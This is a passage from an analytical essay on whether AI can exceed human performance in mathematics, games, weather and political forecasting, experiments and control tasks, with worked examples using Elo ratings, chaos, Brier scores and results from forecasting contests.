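### Proofs that people don't yet understand

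Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they don't learn that from a file of 17 million lines. The Fields medallist James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and said that no human fully understood it yet. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter warning that using open problems to test new models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

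This is a serious complaint about the proofs' value to mathematics, but it isn't evidence that the machines lack capability. A correct proof that experts can't follow is, if anything, harder to explain as human work done faster. The proof's length tells us little either way, because more than 99% of the original Lean code was unnecessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines and then, by compressing it as hard as they could, to 76,000.

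Understanding may also come later. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. This has already happened with OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations. In *Finite-time blowup for 2D unforced IPM* (2026), researchers used the public version of ChatGPT to help them understand how the blowup in that proof worked, then proved that a blowup can also occur, without any external force, in the equations for a fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand.

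## How much room a task leaves above human performance

Some tasks have a best possible result. If people already come close to it, a machine can't do much better, even with unlimited computing power. Mathematics always leaves room for a better solver, because mathematicians can keep looking for new theorems.

### Games with a perfect score

Two players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 362,880 orders, and the game ends in a draw if both play correctly. Many children work out how never to lose, and no machine can beat a child who has. A machine that sets traps might still win more games than the child against careless opponents.

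Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team had run dozens of computers on the problem almost continuously since 1989. They avoided examining every position by working backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searching forwards from the start until they had enough replies to reach those positions without losing. Yampolskiy points out that nobody can improve on a complete solution.

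The best human checkers player was close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years of top-level competition. He beat Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992 but had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007). A perfect program would have drawn nearly all its games with Tinsley and beaten almost everyone else, so the room above human performance depends greatly on which humans the program is compared with.

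Nobody has solved chess, which has more than 10^40 positions. Most experts think that perfect play is a draw there too, but people are much further from it. Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating system. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts 1/2. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a 200-point lead, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.76. Only differences matter. If every player improved by the same amount, no rating would change, so a rating can't show by itself how far a player is from perfection.

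Researchers can measure how far a player is from perfect play in Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets MoHex's rating to zero, so every other player's rating is its distance below perfect play.

Chess has no perfect player to measure against, so researchers estimate the rating of perfect play indirectly. In 2011 the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used a chess program to judge how far players' moves fell short of the best ones. The average shortfall shrinks as ratings rise, and extending the trend to zero gives perfect play a rating of roughly 3,600, though the program that judged the moves was itself imperfect.

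We can estimate a perfect chess player's Elo rating from how often a strong player could draw against it. Suppose Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2,882, drew one game in ten and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 0.95 per game, which puts it 512 points higher, at about 3,390. If Carlsen drew one game in a hundred, its rating would be about 3,800, and if he drew one in a thousand, about 4,200. Nobody knows which figure is closest.

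Ratings for machines add more uncertainty. *Giraffe* (2015) put the best chess programs above 3,200 but warned that people and programs had played too few official games to link their rating scales accurately. Even so, the lowest of these estimates puts perfect play about 500 points above the highest human rating.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Games have fixed rules and no hidden starting conditions. Someone forecasting the weather has to start from measurements, which always contain errors, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is δ × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest that its users can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

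t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

A forecast's error doubles every (ln 2)/λ days, where λ is the error's exponential growth rate per day. Suppose that it doubles every two days, that the starting temperature is right to within 0.1 degrees, and that users can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. Five doublings turn 0.1 into 3.2, so the forecast horizon is ten days. Measuring the starting temperature a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1000)/(ln 2) = 9.97 doublings, which moves the horizon to about 30 days. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Faster machines improve exhaustive search just as little.

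Real weather is less predictable than this, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. A gust can change completely in a minute, while a storm system takes days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that this can put a fixed limit on the horizon. Suppose the first halving of the starting error gains two days, and each later halving gains 70% as much as the one before. Then even infinitely many halvings gain only

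2 / (1 − 0.7) = 6.7 days.

Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Computers passed unaided people at weather forecasting decades ago, since nobody can predict next week's weather by looking at the sky, but they still have room to improve. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well. The centre's forecasters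 use AI models themselves, so the model predicted paths better than people who had machines to help them.

If the error in a storm's predicted position doubled every two days, gaining one day would mean dividing the error by √2, a 29% cut. The two results therefore describe improvements of roughly the same size, although they compare the model with different forecasts. Chaos still limits how far ahead a storm can be predicted, but the extra day shows that earlier forecasts fell well short of that limit. An extra day also matters a great deal to people deciding whether to evacuate a city.

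### Forecasting political events

Nobody has an equation for how errors grow in predictions of elections or wars, so the limit there is harder to find. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people have nearly reached it. They think few real-world tasks leave as much room above human performance as chess does, and that in many tasks most of the remaining error can't be removed because the events are partly random. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events.

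The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows what "irreducible" means. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events of some type happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% every time averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Any other fixed forecast scores worse; saying 60%, for example, averages 0.22.

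But suppose someone finds a clue that divides these events into two equal groups, one in which 90% happen and one in which 50% do. Forecasting 90% for the first group and 50% for the second lowers the average from 0.21 to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The 0.21 was the lowest achievable average only for people without the clue. A machine that reads more, or notices more in what it reads, could therefore go below a limit that looked like chance to everyone else.

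The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits its Pros, ten people with excellent records, against a team of the ten best AI bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the spring contest, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the Pros'. The table's last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome the Pros put at 60%.

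| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Bots' probability where the Pros said 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the gap between the teams was small enough that, if they were equally good, luck alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

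An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a single contest involves a lot of luck.

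ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with 2026 systems relies on extrapolation.

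Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also objects that many of the questions can be answered from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

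*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can match people by copying human forecasts it has found. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of ForecastBench's forecasters scored worse than the market prices they had been given, and that none clearly beat those prices after accounting for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest to doing so.

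A cluster of forecasters with accuracy just below that of market prices is weak evidence that prices are near the limit of what anyone can know, because a forecaster who copies the price can't beat it. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, they kept the probability of a cut at 100% while the market's estimate stayed in the low nineties, and the Fed cut rates.

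Other signs suggest that people haven't reached the limit. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that the team Samotsvety consistently beats ordinary superforecasters, although in 2010 most people would probably have thought such a team impossible.

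That essay answers an argument by Daniel Reeves that even simple statistical models may be close to the limit of accuracy. His 2010 study found that prediction markets were only 3 to 6% more accurate than such models at predicting sports results and films' takings. The essay replies that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, using drafts and salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. On sports, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of someone who says 50% every time. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly about politics and world affairs, the Pros' score is 0.13 better than that baseline. The essay gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, a personal judgement supported by a few rough analogies.

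Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, points to flaws in forecasting bots that developers could fix, such as their inability to read some web pages that people can. The bots also do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, so they can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical data where people have to rely on judgement.

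The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. That miss alone proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but somebody could correct an error that always goes in the same direction.

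Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because machines have matched the best human forecasters but not clearly beaten them. The evidence is weaker for their explanation, that people are near the limit. The bots caught up only in 2026, and they would also be level with people for a while if they were on their way to overtaking them. If the bots' score against the Pros is still close to zero in two years, despite much better models, a ceiling will look far more likely. The bots have also matched people only on ordinary questions that resolve within months. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

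### Experiments that take their own time

Some work involves waits that thinking a million times faster doesn't shorten. For example, some information doesn't exist until somebody runs an experiment. Gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell can become a million in about seven hours. Human cells in a dish take roughly a day to divide, so the same growth takes about 20 days. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Building a chip factory also usually takes several years.

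Better thinking can reduce the number of times a researcher has to wait for results. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take an average of about 43 years. A laboratory with 1,024 dishes could test them all in a month, but ten dishes are enough if the compounds are mixed. The laboratory numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. The first dish gets a mixture of every compound whose first digit is 1, the second gets every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a month, the bacteria will have died only in the dishes that match the 1s in the working compound's number, which identifies the compound.

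The plan fails if the compounds interfere with one another, and it can't reduce the time below the one month that the task itself requires. The rest of the 43 years came from the method, and a better solver, whether a person or a machine, could avoid it.

Simulation can sometimes remove the need to wait for results. Human forecasters learn slowly because they have to wait for events to happen, and once they know how an election turned out, they can't forget it. Developers can wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of the news from before a past event, and have it forecast that event repeatedly with different instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute is also testing AI on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with real events.

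A simulation is useful only if it resembles the real thing, and somebody usually has to check that by experiment. AlphaFold, for example, could learn to predict protein shapes only because laboratories had already worked out so many of them.

### What a small advantage is worth

Even where people are close to the ceiling, the remaining gap can be valuable. Gwern questions the assumption that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly better reward, and uses chess as an example. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of about 3,358, against Carlsen's peak of 2,882. By the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score per game would be

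1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94.

If no games were drawn, Carlsen would win 6% of them. To win a five-game match he would need at least three wins, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.06^3 × 0.94^2 + 5 × 0.06^4 × 0.94 + 0.06^5 = 0.002.

Komodo would win 99.8% of matches. Its lead of 476 points is sizable, but it builds up from many moves that are each only slightly better.

Draws complicate the calculation, because Komodo could reach an expected score of 0.94 by winning 88% of games and drawing the other 12%, rather than by winning 94% and losing 6%. It would then never lose a five-game match, and would fail to win one only if all five games were drawn, a chance of about 1 in 40,000.

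Draws can hide an advantage between nearly equal players. Suppose the stronger player wins 10% of games and draws the rest, for an expected score of 0.55. A five-game match would end in a tie 59% of the time. Over 100 games, the chance that the stronger player won none would be about 1 in 38,000. If perfect play leads to a draw, two perfect players would tie every match, however long.

Small differences also compound when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point per step, and would score almost the same on a test of single steps as someone who gets 99.9% right. But the first person finishes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, while the second finishes it 90% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the figures are 0.004% and 37%.

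An advantage too small to measure in a forecasting contest can still be worth a lot of money in a betting market. Suppose a market prices an event at 50%, but a trader knows the true chance is 52%. Staking 4% of the current balance on each of a thousand such bets would typically multiply the trader's money by 2.2, before fees. On the Metaculus scale, forecasting 52% instead of 50% adds an average of only 0.08 points per question, while the spring comparison between bots and Pros had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Two teams could therefore look equal in such a contest even if one could make large profits by betting against the other.

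One of Preseen's developers used a bot to turn $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it isn't good evidence of what a typical bot earns. Growth at that rate also can't continue, because another seven months of it would produce more than $100 billion, which is more than the market could supply. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that the bot had already taken most of the easy money and that rivals with similar AI were now competing for the rest.

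It may also be possible to control a system that nobody can predict. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. A one-metre pole balanced upright with a weight at the top is unstable. Any error in measuring its tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, or 271 times in a minute, so predicting its tilt a minute ahead would require a starting measurement about 4 × 10^81 times as precise as the prediction. But anyone who can see the pole and move its base can keep it upright with small corrections, without forecasting more than a fraction of a second ahead.

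In control problems, reacting faster can let a machine do things people can't. People take about 0.2 seconds to react, and in that time the tilt of the one-metre pole nearly doubles. The tilt of a 15-centimetre pole grows fivefold, which is why people can balance a broom on one hand but not a pencil. A machine with a fast camera and motor can balance the pencil. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks need such speed, and that people can build automated tools for those that do while keeping control of the whole system. They argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, though they accept that in chess the human partner can do little better than defer to the machine.

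A machine that forecast elections no better than the best people might still change the result of one if it were better at persuading voters. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that the tests they reviewed asked people to do things that risked little or nothing, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.
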